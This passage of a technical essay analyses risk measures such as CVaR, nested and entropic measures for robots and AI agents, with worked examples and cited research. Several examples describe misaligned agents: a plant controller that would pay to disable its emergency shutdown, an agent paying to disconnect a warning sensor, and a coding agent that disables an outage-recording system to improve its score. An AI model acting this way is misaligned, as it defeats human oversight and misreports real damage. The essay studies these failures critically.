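Shut down: 0.04 × 50 / 0.05 = 40

The controller plans to repair. When a leak occurs, the controller applies the same alpha to the outcomes that are still possible. The worst 5% of these are now all failed repairs, so repairing scores 200 and the controller shuts the plant down.

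A controller that foresees this would give up as much as 16.8 in advance for a lock that prevents it from shutting the plant down. Its designers would probably object, because they may be relying on the emergency stop.

The controller could avoid the problem by keeping to its original plan. But its response to a leak would then depend on how likely the leak was when it made the plan. If a leak had been 50% likely, failed repairs would have made up the worst 5% of outcomes from the start, and the controller would have planned a shutdown. Two controllers with identical leaks would therefore act differently because of possibilities that no longer exist. Majumdar and Pavone think a robot's decisions should never depend on scenarios it knows can't occur, a requirement they call the local property.

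They also ask for time consistency, which means that if one option is at least as risky as another in every situation that could arise tomorrow, and today's costs are the same, it should be judged at least as risky today. Singh, Chow and colleagues (2017) warn in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* that agents without this property may deliberately seek losses, or believe a risk limit can be met when it will be exceeded in every possible future.

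### Applying the measure at every step

Majumdar and Pavone recommend a nested measure, which the agent calculates from the last step backwards. If the costs at successive steps are Z₀, Z₁ and Z₂, the nested risk is

Z₀ + ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂))

where each ρ uses only what the agent will know at that step. In the tree, each branch has a risk of −1, so the risk at the start is also −1 and the agent accepts. In the chemical plant, the controller plans from the beginning to shut down after a leak. Singh and colleagues report that, under weak conditions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form.

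The drawback of a nested CVaR is that its caution compounds. It can multiply a bad outcome's probability by up to 1/alpha at every step, whereas a static CVaR can do so only once. Suppose alpha is 10% and a disaster requires six safeguards to fail one after another, each with a probability of 10%. The true chance of disaster is one in a million. A static CVaR agent treats it as one in 100,000, while a nested CVaR agent multiplies it by ten at each of the six steps and so treats the disaster as certain.

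A nested measure also doesn't account for independent losses averaging out over time. Consider 100 independent deliveries, each with a 1% chance of a loss of 100. The expected total loss is 100. At an alpha of 5%, the static CVaR of the total is about 345, while the nested CVaR is 2,000 because it adds up a CVaR of 20 for each delivery.

A designer can compensate with a milder alpha at each step. To keep the largest possible multiplier at ten, alpha has to be about 68% for six steps and 99.8% for 1,000 steps. At 99.8%, the agent is almost risk-neutral about any single step. The right setting also depends on what counts as a step, which is awkward for a robot that could update its plan once a second or ten times a second.

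Even a warning can raise the nested risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident with a loss of 100, and alpha is 10%. If the agent learns the outcome all at once, the CVaR is 10. Now add a sensor that gives a warning 10% of the time, after which the chance of an accident is 10%. The total chance is still 1%, but the nested CVaR is 100. If the agent can't do anything about the warning, it would accept a certain loss of up to 90 to disconnect the sensor.

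Majumdar and Pavone concede that a chain of nested one-step risk measures is harder to interpret than the static CVaR of a total loss, which is easy to explain. They leave open whether a designer can make a measure both consistent and easy to interpret.

### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

The trouble with the sensor is an instance of a general conflict. Kupper and Schachermayer proved in 2009 that very few measures are both time-consistent and indifferent to when the agent receives its information. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, give a version that needs only two time steps. It has these conditions:

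- At every step, the measure is monotone and translation invariant, and gives a loss of zero a risk of zero.
- The measure is time-consistent.
- At the start, any positive chance of a loss, with no gains to offset it, has a positive risk. The technical term for this is relevance.
- At the start, the risk depends only on the probability distribution of the final loss. This is law invariance applied to the whole sequence.
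- Every step brings fresh randomness, rich enough to produce any distribution.

Under these conditions, the risk of a loss X must be

(1/γ) × ln E[exp(γX)]

for some constant γ. This is the entropic risk measure. As γ approaches zero it becomes the expected loss, and as γ approaches infinity it becomes the worst case. It is convex, meaning that it rewards diversification, exactly when γ is zero or more. Among these convex measures, only the expected loss and the worst case are positively homogeneous.

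If Majumdar and Pavone's six axioms and time consistency all had to hold for an agent's total loss, the agent would therefore have to use one of those two rules. Their nested measures are not limited to these rules because they satisfy law invariance at each step but not over the whole sequence. Beiglböck and colleagues consider this concession reasonable because they think law invariance over the whole sequence is too strong a condition when information arrives over time. Nested CVaR satisfies the weaker condition they propose, which lets the risk depend on the timing of that information as well as on the final distribution.

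A designer who wants risk to depend only on final losses has to give up either time consistency or homogeneity. Exponential utility gives up homogeneity, but it is time-consistent only if its degree of risk aversion stays constant. *Dynamic risk measures*, a 2010 survey, shows that an agent that becomes less risk-averse over time still rejects today any plan it is sure to reject tomorrow, but may also reject a plan it is sure to accept tomorrow.

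### Planning with a static CVaR

Many researchers keep the static measure and have the agent hold to its original objective. This usually requires a memory of losses so far. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits the standard solution to Bäuerle and Ott, who in 2011 added a running total of costs to the agent's description of its situation. The method uses the threshold formula from the language-model experiments:

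1. Choose a threshold t for the total loss.
2. Subtract each cost from t as it occurs, so that the agent always knows how much more it can lose before reaching the threshold.
3. Work backwards from the last step to find the actions that minimise the expected overshoot.
4. Repeat for other thresholds, and keep the one with the lowest value of t plus the expected overshoot divided by alpha.

In the chemical plant, the best threshold is zero. After a leak, the controller minimises its expected loss and carries out the repair as planned. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that learn from people's judgements.

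The method is correct but can be hard to use. The running total can take any value, which greatly increases the number of situations the agent has to consider. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) adds that the learning signal becomes sparse. However, *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) shows that an agent does not need a running total if it only has to choose when to stop and receives a single reward when it does.

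### The decomposition that failed

In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed an alternative that became popular, in which the agent tracks its current alpha instead of its costs. In the tree, an alpha of two-thirds at the start becomes 1 on the left branch and one-third on the right, and combining the branches' CVaRs at those levels gives the correct +1. Because alpha always lies between 0 and 1, a computer can cover the range with a grid.

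This method works for evaluating a fixed plan, but Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail when the agent uses it to choose a plan, however fine the grid. Several papers had claimed or assumed otherwise, and other researchers had already applied the method to motion planning for automated vehicles.

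To see the problem, suppose alpha is 50% and two situations are equally likely. In the first, the agent is certain to lose 4. In the second, it chooses between a certain loss of 6 and a coin toss that loses either 10 or nothing. The true CVaR is 6 if the agent takes the certain loss and 7 if it takes the toss, so the lowest CVaR it can achieve is 6.

The decomposition uses the worst division of the tail between the two situations, but it lets the agent pick a different action for each division. If only a little of the tail falls in the situation with the choice, the agent takes the certain loss, and if nearly all of it does, the agent takes the toss. The score is about 5.67, which no plan can achieve. At the division that produces this score, the certain loss and the toss look equally good, so a planner could pick the toss and end up with a true CVaR of 7.

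Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failures to this kind of inconsistency. They prove that the method can underestimate a plan's risk but never overestimate it. Underestimating is the worse error if a designer relies on the figure to certify a machine. They also construct a problem where no single policy based on the current situation and current alpha is best for every starting alpha, and recommend training a separate policy for each one. Hau and colleagues point out that methods that keep a running total of costs don't have these errors.

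### Ten refusals and one acceptance

Even an agent with a perfect planner needs to know which losses to count. At an alpha of 5%, an agent refuses the earlier gamble, which has a 10% chance of losing 100 and otherwise gains 50. It also refuses a package of nine independent gambles of this kind, which has a CVaR of about 28, but accepts a package of ten, which has a CVaR of about −6.

An agent that judges 1,000 such gambles one at a time refuses them all and gains nothing. Accepting them all would bring an average gain of 35,000, with a chance of a net loss below one in 10⁸⁷. Refusing them all is therefore almost certain to leave the agent worse off, even though each refusal follows from its stated attitude to risk.

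An agent may refuse every gamble even when it knows more are coming. Suppose it will face ten, sees each result before the next offer, and applies its alpha afresh to the gambles that remain. Translation invariance makes past gains and losses irrelevant, so it will refuse the tenth gamble. The ninth is then effectively the last, so it will refuse that too, and so on back to the first. It takes none of the gambles, although at the start it would prefer taking all ten. *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, by the philosopher Orri Stefánsson, analyses this kind of problem as a game in which the decision-maker's successive selves fail to coordinate.

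Other philosophers use long sequences of decisions to argue against risk aversion itself. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), Johanna Thoma argues that Buchak's theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does if people should judge whole courses of action, and no longer describes a steady attitude to risk if they may judge choices one at a time. Michael Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that nearly everyone would prefer a consistent policy of maximising expected value across a long series of moral decisions. Hayden Wilkinson disputes such arguments in *Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?* and concludes that risk aversion survives them.

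The averaging argument is strong for a delivery robot that takes thousands of small, independent risks. It is much weaker for catastrophes. If one of the agent's gambles has a 5% chance of losing 10 million, average gains of 35,000 from all the others barely change the CVaR. (An agent with exponential utility accepts a package of identical, independent gambles exactly when it would accept one of them.)

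### Copies that fail together

A fleet can face as many decisions in a day as one robot faces in a lifetime. If 1,000 copies are each offered the gamble above once, and their failures are independent, accepting is less risky under a measure applied to the whole fleet, while refusing is less risky under a measure applied to each copy. Even if every copy minimises the fleet's risk, its best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. It should refuse if it expects the other 999 to refuse, and accept if it expects them to accept.

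But copies that share software may also share its faults. Suppose each copy still has a 10% chance of failing, but half of that chance comes from a flaw that would make every copy fail at once. The whole fleet then fails in the worst 5% of outcomes. The CVaR is 100 per copy, whether the fleet has ten copies or a million, and an agent using this measure rejects the gamble.

A large fleet can average out the remaining independent failures, so the agent accepts as long as the chance of the flaw is below about 1.35%. Testing one copy many times in ordinary conditions may reveal the 10% failure rate without showing how much of it comes from a common cause, so an agent that has the right odds for each copy could still be wrong about the fleet.

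Applying the risk measure to the whole fleet can also make agents more cautious. Suppose a million copies, each with an alpha of 5%, independently accept a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion disaster for about $200,000. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 63%. The fleet's gains of $200 billion would cover purely financial losses many times over. But if a disaster would also destroy the gains, the fleet's CVaR is the full loss, and the fleet would reject a policy that every copy would accept on its own.

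### Whose choice is it?

Which losses to count depends partly on whom the agent acts for. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. If a self-driving car stands in for its user, its designers should frame a decision as one driver would. If it stands in for the people who design or regulate such cars, the designers should consider the combined effect of all the cars' choices.

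In her earlier summary for the London School of Economics, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma says the two perspectives obviously differ when cars affect one another. An individual driver must take other people's driving as given, while a designer can ask which style would be safest if every car adopted it. She argues that the choice of perspective also matters when the cars don't interact, as long as their decisions involve risk. The package of ten gambles is an example.

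She adds in the abstract of her talk at the Global Priorities Institute that people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large gambles. Expected utility theory rules out this inconsistency but doesn't determine which attitude should change. A regulator therefore can't simply copy human behaviour, because people's caution about one gamble may conflict with what they would want for a thousand such gambles.

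Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask whose attitude to risk an AI agent should have. In their three papers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, they distinguish two models. Under the proxy model, the agent represents its user and should share the user's attitude to risk. Under the off-the-shelf tool model, the agent is more like a product, and its developer sets or restricts its attitude to risk in advance.

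The proxy model allows for differences in how much risk people will accept. But Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that an agent calibrated to a reckless user could endanger other people and expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability. They also worry about "responsibility gaps", where nobody is accountable for what the agent did. These concerns are reasons to limit the risk attitudes a user can choose, especially where bystanders bear the losses.

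A limit on each user's alpha would not control the risk from the whole fleet. If a million users each choose an alpha of 5%, the developer still faces the 63% chance of disaster from the previous example. The developer could also limit the fleet's combined losses, but would then have to divide that limit among users who don't know what the others' agents are doing.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also examine how an agent could learn a user's attitude to risk through imitation, instructions or a model of the user's preferences, and argue that some ways of collecting the data are much more reliable than others. But even reliable answers about single gambles don't show how widely that attitude applies. Someone who refuses one gamble may be applying an alpha of 5% to that gamble alone or to a lifetime's losses, and an agent has to know which before it decides about the next thousand gambles.

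In Forethought's proposal, Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every copy of an AI, so they don't have to decide whether "the AI" means one running copy or all copies with the same weights. Each copy then has a reason to cooperate whether or not it cares about the others' earnings, and a developer can afford this at about 10 cents a day per copy. A CVaR agent deciding whether to accept the gamble does have to settle what "the AI" means, because the two readings lead to opposite choices.

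## Errors in the agent's probabilities

Most of the calculations so far assume that the agent knows the true probabilities. A real agent gets them from data, a simulator or somebody's judgement, all of which are least reliable about rare disasters. Defenders of distortion risk measures rightly point out that a measure designed for caution about bad luck also gives some protection against wrong probabilities.

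### Protection against a wrong model

This protection follows from the worst-case description of coherent measures in the first section. Under that description, CVaR is the highest expected loss over all models that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/alpha. *Convex Risk Measures*, Föllmer and Knispel's survey of the mathematical theory, describes the models in such a set as plausible ones that serve as stress tests.

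Suppose a delivery drone has a 2% chance of a crash costing 500 and an 8% chance of damage costing 50, and alpha is 5%. The limit is then a factor of 20. To find the worst model in the set:

1. Raise the probability of the most expensive outcome as far as the limit allows. The crash goes from 2% to 40%.
2. Give what remains to the next worst outcome. The limit would allow 160% for the damage, but only 60% remains.
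3. Give nothing to flights without damage.

The expected loss under this model is 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 50 = 230. Averaging the worst 5% of outcomes directly gives (0.02 × 500 + 0.03 × 50) / 0.05, which is also 230.

The two calculations always give the same result. Multiplying every probability in a permitted model by alpha gives each outcome at most its original probability and makes the total alpha. Choosing a model is therefore the same as choosing which part of the original probability, totaling alpha, to count, and the worst choice is to count the worst outcomes.

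The drone's expected loss is 14 if its probabilities are right, and at most 230 if no true probability is more than 20 times the drone's figure. This guarantee covers only the expected loss. If the designer wants to limit the true CVaR at 5% and the probabilities may be too low by a factor of five, the agent has to use an alpha of 1%, because the factor of five multiplies the factor of 20 that a 5% CVaR already allows.

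Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, prove a similar result for agents that make many decisions. An adversary can multiply the probability of what happens at each step, but the product of the multipliers along any path must stay within a fixed limit. The highest expected total loss the adversary can cause is the CVaR of the total loss, at an alpha of 1 divided by the limit. With a limit of 20, the adversary could make one failure 20 times as likely, or each of two successive failures about 4.5 times as likely. Nested measures reset the limit at every step, which Chow and colleagues consider very conservative.

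One experiment compared two simulated vehicles crossing a grid with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, a collision cost 40, and noise sent the vehicle to a random neighbouring cell 5% of the time. The risk-neutral vehicle was trained to minimise its average cost, and the other to minimise CVaR at an alpha of 11%. After training, the map was changed by giving each obstacle a 50% chance of moving by one cell. Over 400 runs on the changed map, the risk-neutral vehicle failed more than 120 times and the CVaR vehicle failed 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR vehicle's costs were only about 4% higher.

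The theorem doesn't explain this result, though. When an obstacle moves into a cell that the vehicle expects to find empty, the chance of a collision there rises from zero to near certainty, and no finite budget covers that. The CVaR vehicle probably did well because it kept its distance from obstacles in case noise pushed it into them, and the same distance protected it when the obstacles moved. A risk-neutral vehicle with a larger penalty for collisions might have kept its distance too. (The researchers planned the routes with the decomposition that Hau and colleagues later showed to be unreliable. The CVaR route may therefore not have been the best one available, but the failure counts still stand.)

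### Outcomes the model leaves out

If the drone's model doesn't include the possibility of falling on a crowd, CVaR gives that outcome no weight, because it can only multiply a probability of zero. This is true whether alpha is 5% or one in a million. Planning for the worst case doesn't help either, because the agent considers only the outcomes in its model. In Föllmer and Knispel's formal statement, every model in CVaR's set must give zero probability to anything that has zero probability in the original model.

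A very low estimate can be nearly as bad. If the drone estimates the chance of hitting a crowd at one in a billion and the true chance is one in a thousand, its estimate is too low by a factor of a million. The guarantee then holds only at an alpha of one in a million or less, where the drone would refuse almost any flight.

An agent that uses a distortion risk measure ignores any danger its model leaves out, as does one that maximises expected utility. But putting more weight on the tail can make an agent pay more to avoid a danger it has modelled, even when the alternative is just as dangerous. Suppose plans A and B each carry a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000, and the agent's model includes the danger only for A. At an alpha of 1%, the CVaR is 500 for A and zero for B, so the agent would pay up to 500 to switch from A to B, which is no safer. A risk-neutral agent with the same model would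 pay at most 5.

The more weight an agent gives to the disasters in its model, the more it will give up to avoid them, even if that means risking disasters that the model omits. This problem is likely to grow with the number of plans the agent can consider, because a plan with an unmodelled danger looks safer than it is and so is more likely to be chosen.

### How large the errors can be

Suppose the agent's model includes a harm of 1,000 with a probability of 0.1%, when the true probability is 0.5%. The agent calculates the expected loss as 1 instead of 5, an error of 4, and CVaR at 1% as 100 instead of 500, an error of 400.

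Both figures are five times too low, so the two errors are proportionally equal. But the CVaR agent's decisions are off by more than a factor of five. In the test gamble, an agent with an alpha of 1% should demand a benefit of 1,000 before it takes the risk, but with the wrong probability it demands only 111, about a ninth of the correct amount. A risk-neutral agent should demand about 5 but demands about 1.

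Even with its mistake, the CVaR agent is more careful than a risk-neutral agent that knows the true probabilities, demanding 111 rather than 5. Its figure of 100 is a poor estimate of the true CVaR but is safely above the true average.

A general bound on the error uses the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. Picture each distribution as sand heaped along a line of possible losses. The distance is the least work it takes to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. In the example, 0.4% of the probability has to move from a loss of 0 to a loss of 1,000, so the distance is 4. For any two distributions with finite averages,

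change in CVaR ≤ (Wasserstein distance) / alpha

The example reaches this limit exactly, because 4/0.01 = 400.

The proof pairs the true and modelled loss distributions so that each scenario has a true loss X and a modelled loss Y, and the average absolute difference between them is as small as possible. That minimum is the Wasserstein distance. By subadditivity, CVaR(X) is at most CVaR(Y) + CVaR(X − Y). The last term is a weighted average of X − Y in which no scenario has more than 1/alpha times its ordinary weight, so it is at most the Wasserstein distance divided by alpha. Swapping X and Y gives the same bound on CVaR(Y) − CVaR(X).

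For other concave distortions, the steepest slope of g replaces 1/alpha in the bound. The distortion for the worse-of-two-draws measure has a slope of at most 2, so the measure's error is at most twice the distance. The square-root distortion is infinitely steep at zero, so it has no such bound. If the model omits a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000, the distance is 0.001 and the square-root measure is too low by 1. If the model omits a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a million, the distance is the same but the measure is too low by about 32.

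To use the bound, a designer has to know roughly how far the model is from the truth, but a catastrophe missing from the model can make that distance almost any size. Omitting a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion can increase the distance by as much as $10,000, and therefore the error in CVaR at 1% by as much as $1 million.

### Heavy tails

Some kinds of loss follow a power law, under which extreme losses are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of a loss above x is x to the power −a, for x of 1 or more. A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail:

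| Exponent a | Expected loss | VaR at 1% | CVaR at 1% | Square-root measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 3 | 21.5 | 64.6 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 11 | 65.8 | 724 | infinite |
| 1 | infinite | 100 | infinite | infinite |

The entropic risk measure is infinite in every row of the table. An agent that believes the tail exponent is 1.5 when it is 1.1 underestimates CVaR by a factor of about 11. It could easily make that mistake, because it can estimate how heavy the tail is only from the rare extreme losses in its data.

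If losses have a power-law tail with an exponent of 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. CVaR is then infinite at every alpha, because no concave distortion gives a lower figure than the expected loss. An agent can't use it to rank a one-in-a-million chance of facing such a tail against the certainty of facing it, since both score infinity. VaR stays finite only because it excludes the largest losses.

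Losses are limited in practice, so a designer could cap them at a very large figure, but the score would then depend on the cap. With an exponent of 1, CVaR at 1% is about 1,021 if the cap is a million and about 1,942 if it is ten billion. The agent will have no data on losses anywhere near either cap.

### The dispute over robustness

Banks estimate their risks from past or simulated losses, and mathematicians have disagreed about whether CVaR is stable enough to estimate this way. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, argue that a risk measure can't be judged separately from the method of estimating it. They took 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio, with a VaR of $8.9 million and a CVaR of $9.3 million at an alpha of 1%. They then added one more scenario and varied the size of its loss.

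The effect of an added loss on VaR had a limit, however large the loss, while the effect on CVaR grew without limit. With 1,000 scenarios, CVaR at 1% is the average of the ten worst losses, so one extra loss of $20 million raises it by about 12%, and one of $200 million would triple it. The estimate of CVaR also responded differently to the same added loss when Cont and colleagues first fitted a normal or a Laplace distribution to the losses.

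They conclude that robustness and subadditivity conflict. By robustness they mean, following the statistician Hampel, that a small change in the distribution behind the data should change the distribution of the estimates only slightly. VaR essentially meets this requirement, but no coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses can meet it.

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to Hampel's definition of a small change because his distance between distributions takes hardly any account of the size of extreme losses. Moving one ten-thousandth of the probability from a loss of zero to a loss of a billion changes the distribution by a distance of at most 0.0001, but raises CVaR at 1% by 10 million. A measure that is robust in Hampel's sense must therefore be nearly insensitive to the tail. Krätschmer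 and colleagues point out that even the expected loss fails his test. *Law-invariant risk measures* (2014) also takes the view that Hampel's requirement would essentially prevent a measure from distinguishing between different kinds of tail.

*Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011), a reply to Cont and colleagues, argues that robust risk measures always create pathological financial positions, which it calls "Good Deals". VaR clearly has this weakness, because an agent can sell any amount of insurance against an event rarer than alpha and lower its VaR with each sale.

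Krätschmer and colleagues give each measure an index of robustness rather than a pass or a fail. The index is 1/p, where p is the smallest power, of at least 1, such that the measure is finite for every loss whose pth power has a finite average. If there is no smallest power, p is the lower limit of such powers. Expected loss and CVaR both have an index of 1, the highest that any convex measure can have. The square-root distortion has an index of one half, because it needs a little more than a finite average of squared losses to be finite. That is also why it became infinite in the table at an exponent of 2, when CVaR was still 20.

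This is a good result for CVaR, but the index is 1 at every alpha, while the Wasserstein bound allows errors 50,000 times larger at an alpha of one in a million than at 5%. The index doesn't reflect this difference because it concerns very small changes and very large samples, so the bound is more useful to a designer with a fixed amount of data.

Krätschmer and colleagues have the better argument about catastrophes, since an agent isn't usefully cautious if its risk estimate hardly moves when a billion-dollar loss appears in its data. But the instability that Cont and colleagues found could lead an agent that recalculates its CVaR after every incident to abandon a good plan because of one faulty sensor reading. With a smaller alpha, the agent's decisions rest on fewer observations.

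### Adding doubt about the model

Queeney and Benosman apply the measure to models instead of outcomes. At every step, their agent calculates the ordinary expected cost in each possible environment, and then applies a distortion risk measure across the environments. For example, suppose an action can cause an accident costing 1,000, and the agent has three models of how likely that is:

| Agent's confidence in the model | Chance of an accident | Expected loss |
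|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 15% | 1% | 10 |
| 5% | 10% | 100 |

The expected loss averaged over all three models is 7.3. Applying CVaR at 5% across the models gives 100, the expected loss under the most pessimistic one. If the agent knew that the chance of an accident was exactly 0.73%, the score would be only 7.3, because this agent is averse to uncertainty about the probabilities but risk-neutral when it knows them.

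Queeney and Benosman prove that their method is equivalent to a form of distributionally robust reinforcement learning, in which an adversary changes the weights on the models to make the agent's results as bad as possible. That approach usually requires a search for the worst weights throughout training. Their method avoids the search and needs data from only one training environment. They report robust performance and safety on simulated control tasks when they altered the environments after training. But the adversary can only reweight models that the agent already has, so if none of them includes an accident that destroys a city, that possibility gets no weight.

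A designer who also worries about bad luck can measure risk under each model and use the highest result, a combination that Föllmer and Knispel discuss. In the example, CVaR at 5% is 20, 200 and 1,000 under the three models, so the score is 1,000. Adding models can raise the score but never lower it, which brings back the problem of excessive pessimism.

Other researchers specify an ambiguity set, the set of probability models that the agent must allow for. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) combines CVaR with such a set. If the set has a fixed size, the worst-case representation turns the problem into one that existing risk-sensitive algorithms can solve. The paper also covers sets that depend on the agent's decisions, which is realistic because an agent often knows less about the results of an unfamiliar action.

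A set can also contain every distribution within some Wasserstein distance d of the agent's estimate. This set includes outcomes that the original model leaves out, but if losses have no upper limit, the highest CVaR in the set is the original CVaR plus d/alpha. Using the same d for every plan therefore adds the same amount to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The designer can change the ranking by using a larger d for plans that the agent understands less well, or by drawing the set around physical quantities such as the positions of obstacles, so that plans score worse if a small error in those positions would cause a large loss.

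Bank regulators chose a simpler remedy. After the financial crisis, the Turner Review criticised banks' excessive reliance on a single model. The Basel Committee then introduced "Stressed Value at Risk", based on periods of severe financial stress. A robot's designer can similarly add a disaster to the model by hand, much as Eom and Ersal added an imaginary worst case to their planner's data. But the designer has to guess the disaster's probability, which strongly affects the score. At an alpha of 1%, a $10 billion disaster adds $1 million to the score if the guess is one in a million and $10 million if the guess is one in 100,000.

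The designer also has to specify which plans make the disaster more likely. A disaster that is equally likely under every plan gives the agent no reason to prefer one plan to another, and it can make the agent less cautious about everything else, as in the earthquake example.

It may also help to report how much a score depends on the choice of model. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) proposes an absolute, a relative and a local measure of model risk. It treats model risk as separate from the robustness that Cont and colleagues studied. Their test included estimating the distribution, whereas the 2013 paper takes a reference distribution as given.

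### Right probabilities and the wrong objective

Better probabilities can't prevent every disaster. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who also proposed the scale of catastrophe described in the first section, consider an agent that knows exactly how its environment works but has the wrong objective. It maximises a proxy for what its designer wants, such as a scoring model trained on people's choices.

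Marklund and colleagues argue that under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. A safe proxy objective would have to contain a great deal of information about the designer's preferences, all of which the designer would have to supply. They think the amount required is impractically large.

Under these conditions, an incompetent agent is harmless. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, will probably just fall over. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would do everything it could to bring about outcomes that score highly on that objective, and those outcomes may look nothing like the world people know. The researchers show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

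One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before. Even random changes would rarely do much damage, because writing code that the company will accept takes some skill.

Suppose an agent minimizes the CVaR of its loss, and its loss is the number of outages on record. Honest maintenance leads to 10 outages in 95% of years and 40 in the other 5%. The agent could instead disable the recording system, which guarantees a count of zero but causes 1,000 units of real damage. At an alpha of 5%, the CVaR is 40 for honest maintenance and zero for tampering, so the agent tampers. Lowering alpha won't stop it, because the catastrophe counts as a loss of zero, the best result available, and the damage never appears in the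 tail of the agent's losses.

Putting weight on the tail makes it more attractive for an agent to tamper with its own score. Tampering improves the CVaR agent's score by 40, but a risk-neutral agent's by only 11.5. An agent that tampers may be able to guarantee a good result, and a tail measure rates a guaranteed result above a risky one with the same average. More accurate probabilities would only help the agent tamper more reliably.

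A tail measure could help if the agent were also unsure of its objective. Suppose it is 99% confident that the count of outages is the right objective but gives a 1% chance to another, under which tampering costs 1,000 and honest maintenance costs the same as before. The average cost of tampering is now 10, still less than the 11.5 for maintenance, so a risk-neutral agent tampers. At an alpha of 5%, the CVaR of tampering is 200, compared with 40 for maintenance, so a CVaR agent leaves the recording system alone.

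Marklund and colleagues model an agent that maximises the expected value of one proxy. Their model covers the risk-neutral agent, since averaging two objectives gives another single objective, but it doesn't directly cover this CVaR agent. Yet the CVaR agent refrains from cheating only because one of its candidate objectives counts the damage. To supply such a candidate for every way the agent might cheat, the designer would need much of the information that Marklund and colleagues think is impractical to provide.

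## Objectives that respond to the size of a loss

A designer who wants an agent to accept small gambles but refuse larger versions of them has to give up positive homogeneity. Several risk measures lack this property, and the test gamble, which has a 1% chance of harm L and otherwise brings a benefit of 0.3L, shows how they differ. CVaR at an alpha of 5% accepts this gamble at every size.

### Exponential caution

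The entropic risk measure gives a loss X the score

ρ(X) = (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γX)]

where the coefficient γ sets the degree of risk aversion. An agent with this measure accepts a gamble when the average of exp(γX) is at most 1, so it accepts the test gamble when

0.01 × e^(γL) + 0.99 × e^(−0.3γL) ≤ 1

The first term comes from the harm and grows exponentially with L, while the second comes from the benefit and shrinks towards zero. For small stakes the sum is below 1, and it rises back to 1 when γL reaches about 4.3. If γ is one per million dollars, the agent accepts the gamble up to a harm of about $4.3 million and refuses it at any larger size. If it could choose the size, it would choose a harm of about $2.6 million.

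This agent also limits the chance of any large loss. If the average of exp(γX) is at most 1, the probability of a loss above D is at most e^(−γD), because a higher probability would by itself push the average above 1. The agent therefore accepts a gamble, however large the benefit, only if the chance of losing more than $10 million is at most one in 22,000 and the chance of losing more than $20 million is at most one in 485 million.

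### Other curves

Utility-based shortfall risk lets the designer choose the curve. In the form that Castagnoli and colleagues give, the risk of X is the smallest deposit m for which

E[u(m − X)] ≥ u(0)

where u is an increasing utility function. An exponential u gives the entropic measure again. The measure is convex, and so rewards diversification, exactly when u is concave.

Suppose the utility function u uses the curved cost scale from the discussion of linear valuation, which counts benefits at face value and a harm of L dollars as L + L²/K, with K at $10 million. The agent accepts the test gamble up to a harm of $287 million. A risk-neutral agent with the same cost scale has the same limit, because both agents compare the average utility of acting with that of doing nothing. The shortfall measure also gives the gamble a score in money, equal to the deposit that would make it just acceptable.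 At a harm of $1 billion, the score is about $260 million. A sure loss of one dollar raises the score by exactly one dollar, which isn't true of the curved scale by itself.

Because this agent counts benefits at face value, a large enough benefit can still outweigh any harm. It would accept a 1% chance of losing $10 billion in exchange for a benefit of about $101 billion. The entropic agent would refuse that risk however large the benefit.

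An agent's caution can grow with the stakes even if its utility curve isn't concave. Herdegen and colleagues show that expected utility is sensitive to large losses whenever the disutility of very large losses outgrows the utility of very large gains. For example, an agent that values a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −x^0.9 refuses the test gamble once L passes about 21,700 units. Yet when two losses have the same average, this agent prefers the rarer and larger one, so it would rather face an even chance of losing 2 units than lose 1 for certain.

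### A ceiling at every alpha

CVaR can also become sensitive to large losses if a designer adjusts it. One way is to set a ceiling G on CVaR at each alpha and score a loss by the largest excess over any ceiling:

ρ(X) = maximum over alpha of (CVaR at alpha − G(alpha))

Suppose a designer sets three ceilings:

- The expected loss must be at most zero.
- CVaR at 0.1% must be at most $10 million.
- CVaR at one in a million must be at most $1 billion.

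In the test gamble, the worst 0.1% of outcomes are all harmful, so the agent refuses once L passes $10 million. If the chance of harm were one in 100,000, most of the worst 0.1% would be benefits, and the agent would accept harms up to the third ceiling of $1 billion.

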